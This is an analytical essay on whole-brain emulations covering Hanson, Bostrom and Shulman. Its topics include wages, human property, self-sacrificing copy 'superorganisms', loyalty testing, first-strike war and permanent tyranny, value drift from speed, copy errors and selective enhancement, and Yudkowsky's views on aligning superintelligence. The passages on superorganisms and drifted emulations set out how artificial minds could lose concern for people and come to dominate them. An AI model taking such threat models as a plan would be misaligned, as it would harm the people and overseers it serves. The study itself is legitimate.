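In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that human habits are more useful than Alexander thinks. Workers do better with breaks even when they are well motivated. A wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to those who understand office politics. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job and also writes long essays, is the sort of person an emulation economy would want, much as he is. He finds it strange that Alexander sees value only in the few hours left over.

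Hanson's reply is fair to hard-working people, but most of its evidence comes from workers whom nobody can edit or restart. An employer who restarts a rested copy every hour, for example, doesn't need to give it breaks. A reader of the reply noted that an emulation that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing could take over a whole industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to look for such small savings. Hanson offers no long-term assurances and accepts that it is reasonable to worry about what people will lose.

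The reward switch would also weaken Hanson's argument about law. Emulations with savings and a retirement to look forward to have something to lose by breaking the law, but a worker whose boss controls his pleasure has much less to lose. Humans would then have to rely on the boss to obey the law.

### Humans who own nothing

These property protections would not help a human with no investments, and Hanson expects hardly any humans to earn a living by working. In 1994 he advised people to spread their savings across shares and real estate, and to trade part of their future wages for other assets while those wages were still worth something.

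A very small investment might be enough. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that even $100 would become an enormous sum. If its value doubled every month along with the economy, it would reach about $1.7 billion in two years, but with the 18-month doubling time of Hanson's earlier model, it would reach only $252. People who own a little would therefore be safe if Hanson's highest estimate of growth is right and possibly destitute if it isn't, while people who own nothing would need help in either case.

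The bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book, and the two argued about it by email in 2006. Hanson and Hughes (2007) published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes said that most people had little confidence they would end up better off. Although he owned mutual funds himself, he still felt that unaccountable elites were deciding his future. He wanted a guaranteed basic income for everyone and strong regulation to slow the transition.

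Hanson answered that Hughes hadn't said whom he would take from or give to. Emulations would be the poorest if they were counted individually, so taxing them to support humans would take from the poor to help the relatively rich. If they were counted by copy family, the emulations with the most copies might be the richest. A human with a modest income might be the poorest relative to what he needs to live, because his food costs much more than an emulation's electricity. Hanson is right that these measures conflict, but the last is clearly the one that matters for keeping people alive.

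He also said that keeping emulations' pay high would require severe limits on copying, but giving humans a basic income would not require any such limits. On his figures, a basic income would soon be very cheap. Giving $10,000 a year to each of a billion people would take roughly a tenth of what the world now produces. If the economy doubled every month, the same income would take about one part in forty thousand after a year. If it doubled every 18 months, the income would still take about 6 per cent after a year. The difficult period would be the first few months, when many people had already lost their jobs and the economy was not yet much bigger.

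Seth Baum, who reviewed the book for Scientific American, thinks that even humans with investments would lose them. He expects clever emulations to find a way to take all the income, after which humans would go extinct unless the emulations chose to give them some sort of welfare. He doesn't explain how they would take it, but they might not need to break any law, since trillions of emulations with a vote each could tax human property away. Hanson compares humans to pensioners, but pensioners are safer because they are numerous and they vote.

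Dearnaley's rule, which gives each copy family a single vote, could protect humans from such taxes. Billions of humans would then easily outvote a few hundred copy families, and could award themselves pensions. But the emulations would do nearly all the work and have almost no say in government, and Hanson's advice about integration is largely a warning against such arrangements.

Baum also worries about war. If emulations lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few big bombs could destroy nearly all of them. Humans who lived far away might survive, but their investments would be worthless and many would have forgotten how to live without them.

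Hughes asked Hanson whether he meant giving mutual-fund shares to everyone in the world, which Hughes said he would welcome. This fits Hanson's argument better than a special tax on emulations. Emulations would have their own reasons to protect a stock market in which they also invested, whereas a heavy tax would mark them out as a separate group with a grievance. People would have to receive the shares before the first emulations started work, and sales would probably have to be limited. Otherwise, someone who lost her job in the first month might sell her shares to pay the rent, just before they became very valuable.

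## The case that competition would produce self-sacrificing groups or minds without human concerns

Hanson expects emulations to stay recognisably human. He thinks they would work very hard but still gossip, fall in love and take breaks, because these habits make people better at their jobs. If any of them turned out to be useless, the competition that lowers wages would also put anyone who kept them at a disadvantage. Bostrom fears that competition could keep removing such traits until the competitors had nothing left in them worth caring about. Shulman expects competition to favour groups of copies whose members are willing to die for the group.

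### Renting the parts of a mind

Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution will not necessarily keep producing things people value just because it has done so until now. Leaving aside sudden catastrophes, he describes two ways a society could keep growing richer and more complex while losing everything good in it.

He calls the first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Researchers learn to separate an emulated brain into modules and to connect modules from different brains. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. An emulation can then rent an arithmetic module from a specialist firm when she does her accounts, instead of keeping her own. Later she rents a module that is better than she is at putting thoughts into words, and finally one that reads her goals and makes her decisions. Emulations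 who insist on doing all this themselves enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient than their competitors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an emulation costs $5,000 a year to run, and a fifth of that pays for abilities her job never uses, such as her ear for music. A rival without these abilities costs $4,000. Once competition has pushed pay down to what the rival needs, the first emulation is $1,000 a year short and has to give up either those abilities or the job.

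Each step might be voluntary and harmless, yet the result might be a society with no conscious beings left. People don't usually think that a corporation or a piece of software for adding numbers has experiences, and a network of rented modules might have none either. Bostrom calls such a society "uninhabited", however sophisticated its technology. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, provided that the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. Consciousness makes little difference to how much harm an emulation could do, but its loss is the only reason this scenario would be a disaster.

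Bostrom concedes that modules might work well only when grouped roughly as they are in a human mind. For example, a mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both might have to fit the module that makes decisions. He sees no strong reason to rely on this.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive, high-intensity work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, friendship, sport and philosophy become rare or vanish, because emulations who spend no time on them outcompete those who do.

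### Why play has lasted so far

An objection is that evolution gave people their love of jokes and music, so these things must be useful. One of Bostrom's answers is that human preferences don't fit present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. People also take years to grow up, so the economy has long grown faster than the population, which is why average incomes have risen.

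Emulations would remove this slack. If ten emulations doubled in number every day, there would be more than ten billion in thirty days, and a government that promised each a minimum income would go bankrupt. Colonising space would not help for long. Even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, the resources they reached would grow only with the square of time, while the population could keep doubling.

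Play might instead survive as advertising. Dancing all night or throwing a lavish party is hard for somebody who is ill or poor, so doing it shows others that a person is healthy or rich. But many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulations can copy themselves without a mate. Bostrom adds that auditors could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders now prefer bank statements to expensive watches. Some displays would also be no great loss, and he cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

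The point about auditors seems the most convincing, since an employer who can run a hundred test copies of an applicant doesn't need her to be charming. But Hanson could still be right that play helps people work. If play also helped edited emulations work, the second scenario would be much less bleak.

People who keep their hobbies might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive while their share of the population shrinks. For example, ten thousand emulations might own their computers outright and hold concerts every evening while the population elsewhere grows to ten trillion drudges. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the drudges would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who cared mainly about the ten thousand might find it tolerable, as long as the drudges left them alone.

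### Why one country might not be able to stop it

Preventing ruthlessly efficient minds from appearing at all would be very difficult. Software can check a copy for errors, but new kinds of character could also come from learning, enhancement or unusual combinations of modules. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom thinks only a completely static society, which he doesn't want, could keep new types from arising.

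He would rather change the financial incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their human interests. In the example above, a tax of $1,000 a year on the rival would cancel the advantage she gained by dropping music. The government could leave many unconscious machines alone, since some of them would make everyone richer.

He gives three reasons for not leaving this to the market. The more efficient minds might steal from the others or influence governments in their own favour. People who value leisure might stop valuing it, or make copies who don't, without enough others coming to value it. Finally, a million people might all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each leave somebody else to pay for it.

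A tax in one country would make that country less productive than its neighbours. The competition it removed among citizens would return among countries, and a government that foresaw this might drop the tax before losing anything. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading states or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. It might interfere very little in most people's lives.

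The argument is probably right that an isolated country would fall behind, but such a country could still survive. If defence is cheaper than attack, a country with a tenth of the world's wealth could keep holding concerts for a long time. Bostrom also says that nobody knows whether either scenario is the default course, and that creating a singleton could raise the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression.

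### What a group gains if its members accept deletion

Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms explains how competing emulations might produce a singleton. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims. He argues that such a group would have several advantages over emulations who mainly wanted to stay alive.

One advantage is that every worker can always be fresh. He estimates that restoring copies from their most productive moment might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, a lawyer could spend three hours reading the documents in a case, rest, and then save her state. Forty copies from that state could each draft one part of the argument, hand it in and cease to exist.

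Deletion also lets the group experiment with training. It could teach each of a thousand copies differently, keep the one that learned most, and make the next thousand from it. If each round improved performance by 2 per cent, thirty-five rounds would double it. The group could test changes to the emulation software in the same way. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on deleting the failures and reusing their hardware. Some successful changes might work only on the brain the group was copied from, which would give the group a lead that others could not reproduce.

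The group can use the same methods to make its members trustworthy. Suppose a state needs tax inspectors. It offers bribes to copies of one emulation in staged situations, monitors their software while they decide, and saves a version that refuses. Every inspector copied from that version starts out equally honest. Experience might change an inspector's values after a few months, so the state shuts each one down before then and replaces it with a fresh copy.

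This should work well as long as the real bribes resemble the staged ones. It would work less well against a kind of temptation the testers hadn't thought of, and every inspector would have the same weakness.

Some members might accept deletion because they agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so that being replaced by last night's copy is like forgetting a day. Others might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die once for her country might do it a hundred million times, if other copies could carry on her life's projects. Training could strengthen these attitudes. The first emulation would want her copies to care about one another, for much the same reason as the woman in Wei Dai's copying example.

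### How such groups could win

When wages have fallen to subsistence level, even a modest advantage could be decisive. If each member of a superorganism did twice as much work as an ordinary emulation on the same hardware, the price of the work could fall by half. Ordinary emulations would then earn half of what it costs to run them.

A superorganism could also profit from its improvements more easily than a company could. A company that had trained an exceptional emulation would want to keep her scarce, because unlimited copying would quickly push her pay down to the cost of running her. It would have to rely on patents, copyrights and courts to stop piracy. Shulman points out that the members of a superorganism could agree to limit copying, because they all want the group to profit.

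Governments could forbid such groups, but a country that allowed them might grow much faster. Other countries might then drop their bans to keep up, or the faster-growing country might become strong enough to disarm them. Shulman adds that a society of superorganisms could accept casualties that would horrify anyone else.

In his example, one power consists of self-concerned individuals and the other of superorganisms, and both have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever attacks first destroys the other completely, but the retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's own population.

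A self-concerned citizen would have a one in ten chance of surviving the war. If death counts as zero and a life at peace as one, a life after victory would have to count as more than ten for the attack to be worthwhile. Few people would expect conquest to make their lives ten times better, so the threat of retaliation deters them.

A superorganism would judge the outcome by what the group had left. If a tenth of its members and computers survived, it would need a little over three doublings to recover, since 2³·³ is about 10. If its economy doubled every month, that would take less than four months, and it would then have both territories to itself. Shulman compares the losses to the group's daily deletions and replacements.

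The result depends on some copies and some industry surviving. The superorganism would lose everything if retaliation destroyed every computer and saved state, so its opponents would try to threaten that. The contrast between the two powers is also weaker among emulations than in the example, because self-concerned emulations with backups outside the target area might not be much afraid either if they regarded the backups as themselves.

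A power made up of self-concerned individuals is still at a severe disadvantage, because its opponent's threats deter it but its own threats don't deter its opponent. It therefore has a strong reason to become more like its opponent, and if it did, each side would want to strike first.

### Unselfish members and indifferent groups

The members of a superorganism would be among the least selfish people who ever lived, since they would routinely and willingly die for one another. But none of the advantages Shulman describes requires them to care about anyone outside the group, and in the war example the group gains by being willing to destroy a whole society. A group founded by a very kind person might refuse to attack, but it would then have to survive alongside groups that were willing to.

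Ordinary selfishness has also protected people from their rulers. Soldiers desert when a war is going badly, and officials who fear a trial later may quietly ignore an order. A dictator whose police didn't care what happened to themselves would not face this check. If he also tested them for obedience, he would remove those who would refuse orders out of conscience.

Shulman accepts that superorganisms make permanent tyranny easier. Copies of one saved state could fill an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one officer for every resident. Because each officer would be replaced before his opinions could change, the regime could stay just as harsh indefinitely. The same arrangement could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a ban on dangerous weapons. But officers who restart from the same state every week can't easily learn from mistakes, so even a well-meant system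 could keep repeating them.

His second conclusion is more hopeful. Two countries that distrust each other often can't agree on inspections, because inspectors might steal military secrets. With emulations, each country could contribute copies to a joint team, which would run inside a program that both sides had checked for tampering. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, too short to hide coded secrets, and any one of them could raise the alarm alone. After every visit the team would return to its saved state, so no inspector would remember what it had seen, such as the location of a country's submarines.

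Many groups could join such agreements and eventually form a singleton, which could stop the competition that worries Bostrom. Until then, competition might reward risky changes to minds, including changes that damaged their values. Shulman therefore thinks the best course might be to select, test and encourage benevolent early emulations, so that any superorganisms they formed would still share human concerns.

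### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubts that shared values would spread so far. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that both evolution and human organisations align values much better on a small scale than on a large one. For example, the parts of one brain have more closely matched aims than the members of a family, and a small firm is more united than a nation. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly and get in one another's way.

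He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that anyone can copy into a large system with almost no effort. Values may instead be mixed up with everything else a mind has learned. If so, two copies who learn different trades will probably also come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

Running only brief copies of one central emulation would avoid the drift but lose much of the learning. If one copy spends five years as a surgeon and another spends five years designing bridges, there may be no easy way to combine them into a single emulation with both skills. A copy trained for all jobs may be worse at each one than a specialist. Hanson also expects that making people more loyal to their teams would reduce something else, such as mental agility, because they are already well suited to loyal teams after a very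 long history of living in them.

Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, without belonging to a superorganism. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay. Copies would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other families, and he sees little extra cost in applying the same rules within a family.

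A reader of his post added that sharing values isn't enough. Copies of a man who cares only about himself would all have the same values, but each would care about a different person, so they would fight over the last computer.

Both men expect huge numbers of short-lived copies. Hanson accepts that all the workers in one range of tasks might be copies of a single trained emulation, and that these copies would find it a bit easier to share values. They disagree about whether such unity could extend beyond one occupation to a whole country or the world. A superorganism could keep one saved emulation for surgeons and another for engineers, and test both for loyalty. But it would have to repeat the tests after every long period of training, because somebody with five years of new experience is no longer the person it tested. Whether such unity could spread therefore depends largely on how many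 jobs require years of learning that a fresh copy can't have.

Hanson seems to have the better argument about ordinary business, where firms already get useful work from people with different aims. Shulman's argument is stronger for police, soldiers and inspectors. An employer might want them to be identical, and the same training could be reused many times. Contracts also need someone to enforce them, so they are a poor substitute for loyalty in a war between two powers when no court has authority over both.

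Merging minds might overcome Hanson's objection about specialists. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers artificial connections between brains, which might only improve communication or might join two people into one mind. If the surgeon and the engineer merged, the group could combine their skills and perhaps settle their differences. It would have fewer separate members to be selfish or self-sacrificing, and outsiders would be dealing with something closer to one very capable person. But nobody knows whether two adult minds could combine without losing much of what each had learned.

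### What twins do for each other

Nobody can test whether copies would cooperate, so identical twins are the nearest available comparison. They have nearly the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so comparing them helps separate the effect of genetic similarity from the effect of being siblings.

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged 10 to 82, play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both try to exploit. Identical twins cooperated more often and more consistently than fraternal twins. *Meeting one's twin* describes earlier experiments in which identical twins also worked together better on puzzles, and the more skilful twin let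 the other catch up. This is good for the relationship, but an employer might prefer the more skilful twin to keep going.

In another experiment, however, identical twins worked no harder for each other than fraternal twins did. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) describes how researchers watched 883 twins aged six and a half work either for themselves or for their twin. The effort one twin made for the other was correlated with the effort made in return, to about the same degree in both kinds of pair. The researchers took this as a sign that children return favours regardless of how genetically similar they are. The children may have been too young to show a difference that appears later, or the difference may depend on the task.

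Willingness to die is closer to what a superorganism needs. For *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (2017), Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues telephoned 1,443 Spanish twins aged 47 to 73 and asked how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their life to save their twin's. On a scale from 0 to 10, identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and less than half the gap between women and men. Identical twins whose families had wrongly thought they were fraternal still averaged 7.86, so the result doesn't seem to come only from beliefs about shared genes.

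The interviewers also asked the twins whether they would hit someone who threatened or insulted their twin, and whether it was acceptable to hurt another person to protect their twin. Identical and fraternal twins didn't differ significantly in their answers. In this sample, twins who were more alike were slightly more willing to die for each other, but not clearly more willing to hurt outsiders. This is mildly reassuring, though the evidence is only what people said on the telephone.

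Unlike twins, two copies would share every memory up to the moment of copying, which could help them cooperate. But new copies would never have met, so they would lack the decades that twins have had to build a friendship, and both might think they own the same house. One copy might also have to be shut down every evening so that the other can use the computer, and no twin study has tested whether people would cooperate under such an arrangement.

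### Whether philosophers would call it survival

A person who believes that a copy is still herself may find deletion easier to accept. The PhilPapers surveys asked professional philosophers about a related case, the teletransporter, in which a machine destroys somebody's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. Shulman reports that in 2009 more than a third of the philosophers surveyed thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. A reader's comment on Christ and Pop Culture gives the figures as 36.2 per cent and 31.1 per cent.

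The 2020 survey repeated the teletransporter question and added one about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 35 per cent of 1,575 respondents thought the teletransported person survives and 40 per cent thought the person dies. Of the 1,016 who answered the new question, 27 per cent considered uploading survival and 54 per cent considered it death. The two surveys used different groups of philosophers, so a difference in their teletransporter results wouldn't show that opinion had changed.

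The majority against uploading doesn't mean that most emulations would refuse deletion. People who think a brain scan kills the patient are unlikely to volunteer for one, so the first emulations would come disproportionately from people who disagree. But they might still object to being deleted. In both cases the philosophers considered, only the copy exists afterwards. When an employer deletes a worker at five o'clock, other copies of her remain, but none of them remembers her afternoon. If she fell in love that afternoon, she might be especially unwilling to lose it, even if she believes that she survived the scan.

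As with subsistence wages, a few willing people would be enough. If one adult in a million were both an excellent lawyer and content to end after a single job, a company could choose from several thousand. It could test a candidate's willingness, then save her state and make every worker from it. Someone who remembered ten thousand such jobs might tire of the arrangement, but each new copy would remember agreeing to it only once.

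## Whether a person's values survive long life, editing and enhancement

Choosing a kind person to scan protects others only while the emulation stays like that person. Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about, over time or through modification, that its earlier self need not approve. An emulation's values could drift because it lives for a very long time, because it loses touch with slower people, because the copy contains errors, or because somebody tries to improve it. (Markets can also change which values are common, by favouring some emulations over others, without changing anybody's mind.)

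Running faster probably has little effect by itself on an emulation's values. Hanson once argued that a faster brain should work normally if every part of it speeds up in the same proportion. Another reader in the discussion pointed out that the brain has no single clock and learns partly from the intervals between events, so a fast emulation might have trouble learning from a slow world. Virtual surroundings that ran at the emulation's speed would avoid most of this problem. But speed changes how many years an emulation lives through and whom it can comfortably talk to.

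### Long life

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through fifty subjective years in about 18 days. The nearest evidence on how this would affect it comes from studies that measure the same people's personalities many years apart, though this is only an analogy. Psychologists rank people on a trait such as conscientiousness, then rank them again years later and compare the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept the same place, and a correlation of 0 means that the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

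In *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (2000), Roberts and DelVecchio pooled 152 studies that measured the same people's personalities more than once. Over gaps of about seven years, the correlation between earlier and later scores rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. Longer gaps show more change. In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (2019), Damian, Spengler and colleagues compared 1,795 Americans' answers to personality questions at about 16 with their answers fifty years later, and the correlations averaged roughly 0.3. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Harris, Brett and colleagues traced 174 of the 1,208 Scottish children whose teachers had rated them around 1950, and found no significant correlation. But teachers gave the first ratings, while the subjects and their acquaintances gave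 the second, so the change of raters may explain some of the difference.

People's personalities seem to become more stable by middle age, which is mildly reassuring if companies scan adults. But human lives are too short to show whether that stability would last for centuries. Suppose the correlation between a person's true level of a trait now and in fifty years is 0.5. If it halves again with every further fifty years, it will be about 0.001 after five centuries, and the person's original character will be almost useless for predicting the emulation's. If instead half of the variation between people never changes, the correlation will still be about 0.5.

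The correlations also can't detect a change that affects everyone equally, and a personality trait isn't quite the same as a value. An emulation need not age or retire, so it would miss some of the experiences that change people and perhaps some that keep them stable.

Value drift need not be bad. Most people approve of how they have changed since they were twenty, and one defender of emulation considers such change a basic part of being human. The worry is that nothing corrects it. An emulation that has come to care slightly less about strangers doesn't wish it cared more, so it has no reason to reverse the change, and any later change starts from that lower level of concern. Ordinary people also lack this reason, but their friends and relatives object when they change.

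### Isolation

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience 19 years between weekly phone calls to an old friend. The proponent of uploadism expects an emulation to drift away from its original unless it keeps studying her. He suspects that even near-perfect alignment would usually weaken to caring about her a little, or perhaps to something worse. One of his readers adds that a fast emulation would find human conversation duller and also become much better at it, which would change how it saw people.

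A lone, fast emulation could pause itself while a slower friend was speaking, but it would then lose the extra time that made speed useful. Running several emulations together is easier, since the computing needed for one very fast emulation could instead run several slower ones. People lived in small bands for most of human history, so a few dozen companions might be enough to keep an emulation sane.

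A group's values can drift even if its members are sane. Twelve engineers who had talked only to one another for four hundred years would probably have their own manners and their own idea of who matters. They could correct a member who strayed from the group, but if they all drifted together, nobody would correct them. A larger and more varied population would help, since its members would be less likely to drift in the same direction.

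Regular contact with ordinary people would also help, but an emulation would have to give up much of its speed to get it. If it runs a thousand times faster than a human on nine days out of ten and at human speed on the tenth, it experiences nine thousand days among fast minds for every day among ordinary people. To spend half its experienced life with ordinary people, it could run fast only about one day in a thousand, and would average only twice human speed.

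### Errors in the copy

Long life and isolation could change the values of even a perfect copy, but a flawed copy might start out with values different from the original person's. People with brain damage offer an analogy, especially those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

*Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes a patient called EVR, a respected accountant with a family. When he was 35, surgeons removing a tumour also removed much of his ventromedial frontal cortex on both sides. His IQ remained well above average, but he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt, lost several jobs and divorced twice. *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient With Acquired Sociopathy Due to Ventromedial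 Frontal Damage* (Saver and Damasio, 1991) reports that in later tests he did at least as well as the comparison subjects at predicting the consequences of social behaviour and reasoning about moral dilemmas.

Such damage can also change moral judgements. *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients with damage to this region, twelve with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. The six were more likely to approve of directly harming one person to save several in the most emotionally difficult cases, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group in hiding. On less emotional questions, they answered much like the other two groups.

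These patients show that a fault in a small part of the brain can change how somebody behaves while leaving intelligence, and even knowledge of right and wrong, largely intact. We can't infer from them how likely such a fault would be in an emulation. A tumour or an operation destroys a whole region, whereas scanning errors might be scattered thinly across the brain, and brains cope fairly well with scattered damage. There are also few such patients, and doctors tend to study those with striking problems.

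Drugs for Parkinson's disease are a better analogy for a small error that affects the whole brain. Some of them, called dopamine agonists, imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in movement, reward and learning. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010) covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Of those taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had problems with compulsive gambling, buying, sex or eating, compared with 6.9 per cent of the rest. *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2018) followed 411 French patients. Among those with no such problem at the start, about half of those who took agonists developed one within five years, compared with 12 per cent of those who never took them. The problems tended to fade after patients stopped taking the drugs.

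Doctors chose who received which drug, and all these patients had a brain disease, so the figures may not apply to healthy brains. But they suggest that changing the strength of one chemical signal can give a careful person ruinous desires, sometimes only after years. Many of the patients are ashamed of their gambling and want to stop, so arguably their values survived and only their self-control failed. If the self-control of an emulation running a power grid failed in the same way, it could still harm the people who depended on it for electricity.

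### Gaps that machine learning fills

Builders may have to guess at parts of the brain they can't measure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the activity of individual cells across the human brain will probably stay out of reach for physical and ethical reasons. Builders would then have to extrapolate from animals, infer how a cell behaves from how it looks, or train a neural network to fill the gap.

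The critic who thinks emulation research is harmful on balance argues that training weakens the case that an emulation would inherit the original person's values. Suppose builders can copy a woman's wiring and the electrical behaviour of her cells, but not the slower chemical and genetic changes through which her cells learn. They insert an artificial learning rule and adjust it until the emulation performs well. Many rules would achieve this, but few of them would make the emulation learn as she did. Builders can also measure how useful a mind is much more easily than how humane it is.

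The critic imagines an emulation that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes more alien. At first the copied wiring produces nearly all of its behaviour, but every new memory and habit depends on the artificial rule that changes its connections. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the rule rewrote a random thousandth of the connections each day. After the first day 99.9 per cent would still be original, but only about half would be after two years and less than 3 per cent after ten. At a thousand times human speed, those ten years would pass in less than four days. A team that talked to the emulation at human speed for an afternoon would notice nothing wrong.

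This doesn't mean that the emulation would become cruel. People also differ in how they learn, and a slightly foreign rule might turn a decent person into a different decent person. Recordings made over several weeks of a volunteer's life would help builders choose a better rule. But if the scan destroys her brain, nobody can check how she herself would have changed over the next ten years. The less the builders copy and the more they train, the closer the result comes to a designed AI. (Partial copies might also help developers of designed AI, which is a separate objection to the research.)

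### Raising intelligence without changing preferences

One argument against deliberately enhancing emulations is that engineers can't preserve a person's preferences without a precise theory of what those preferences are, and nobody has one. If engineers greatly changed how an emulation thinks, they couldn't check whether its preferences had changed too. They could make only tiny changes, which would hardly raise its intelligence, or accept some drift in its preferences. A sufficiently improved emulation might understand preferences well enough to preserve them, but it would preserve the ones it had by then, which might differ from the original person's.

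The argument shows that nobody can guarantee stable values, but it doesn't show that the drift would be large. That would require a reason why intelligence and values are hard to separate, and Yudkowsky has suggested one. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so enlarging one part may change which signals dominate. His example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which people struggle with shapes and arithmetic but often talk fluently and are unusually friendly to strangers. One explanation is that the back of the brain is smaller than usual while the front is not, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, have more influence. If so, changing the relative size of brain regions can change whom a person trusts. But that explanation is speculative, and one of Yudkowsky's readers replied that living systems are generally robust to changes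 in their chemistry. Yudkowsky answers that brains are robust only to the conditions they evolved under, so a brain that tolerates several changes may still fail after one more.

Engineers could try to improve an emulation without understanding it by repeatedly keeping the best of many variants, much as Shulman's superorganisms would. Hanson doubts this would achieve much, because almost any random change to a brain is harmful. A defender of the scenario thinks brains are more robust, because some people function quite well after surgeons remove half of the brain, and electrical stimulation already seems to improve a few narrow skills.

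Suppose the process does work. In this example, whose figures are all invented, an emulation makes a hundred variants of herself in each round, tests their problem-solving and keeps the one that scores highest. Problem-solving and concern for strangers are both measured on a scale like that of IQ, where most people are within 15 points of the average. Most changes do a little damage, so each variant loses 0.2 points on both traits on average, but the results vary around that average by about 1 point. The best of a hundred at problem-solving will usually be about 2.5 points above the average variant, so problem-solving rises by about 2.3 points a round, or 115 points in fifty rounds.

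Nobody tests concern for strangers, so its expected change in each round is

change in concern = −0.2 + 2.5*r*

where *r* is the correlation, among the variants, between the effect on problem-solving and the effect on concern. If *r* is zero, the winner's concern is a matter of luck. It falls by an average of 10 points over fifty rounds and is more than 90 per cent likely to end up lower than it began. If *r* is −0.3, perhaps because attention to other people's feelings takes up capacity that could go to the test, concern falls by about 48 points. An emulation who began with average concern would then care less about strangers than 999 people in a thousand do. She never chose this, and in each round the loss was only about one point.

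The result depends heavily on *r*, which could also be positive. If *r* were 0.1, the selection would slightly more than offset the damage. But nobody knows what *r* would be for random changes to a brain. Some clever people are kind, but that is weak evidence about *r* because they became clever by other means.

The defender of the scenario expects a partly drifted emulation to produce a future worse than the best possible but much better than extinction. A critic thinks the emulation is far more likely to keep a taste for power or cruelty and lose its compassion, which could be worse than extinction. The outcome depends largely on whether a value weakens or disappears. A ruler with enormous resources who came to value freedom a little less and comfort a little more could still give people plenty of both, but one who stopped valuing freedom would have no reason to provide any. The process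 also favours founders who can calmly make and delete damaged copies of themselves.

### Enhanced people who are not emulations

Enhancing biological people raises the same question about values, but enhanced people couldn't copy themselves or run a thousand times faster. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compared upgrading a person to superintelligence with inflating a bird to the size of a 747, and said it would be easier to build the aircraft. He thought the danger of insanity grew as enhancement took a brain further from its natural design, and he feared that an evil enhanced human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He worked on AI instead, mainly because he didn't expect useful enhancement to arrive in time, but he wasn't very confident and said he might change jobs if somebody found a safe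 and powerful method.

Yudkowsky now seems much keener on human intelligence amplification. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) reports that he suggests it as a way, or even the main way, to avoid extinction from AGI, provided that somebody can delay AGI for a while. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online material for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the reasoning. Alchemists couldn't tell whether they could make gold or only felt that they could, and AI researchers may be in a similar position. People a step or two beyond Einstein might be able to tell when they had really solved the problem of aligning a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a major problem in aligning these people, because they would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else.

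Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions to human enhancement. The candidates should be visibly altruistic, the enhancement should be slow, and the group should work in a well-designed institution. Governments would also have to stop the race to superintelligence first, since the work might take decades. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they reject the idea that enhanced people could compete with a superintelligence.

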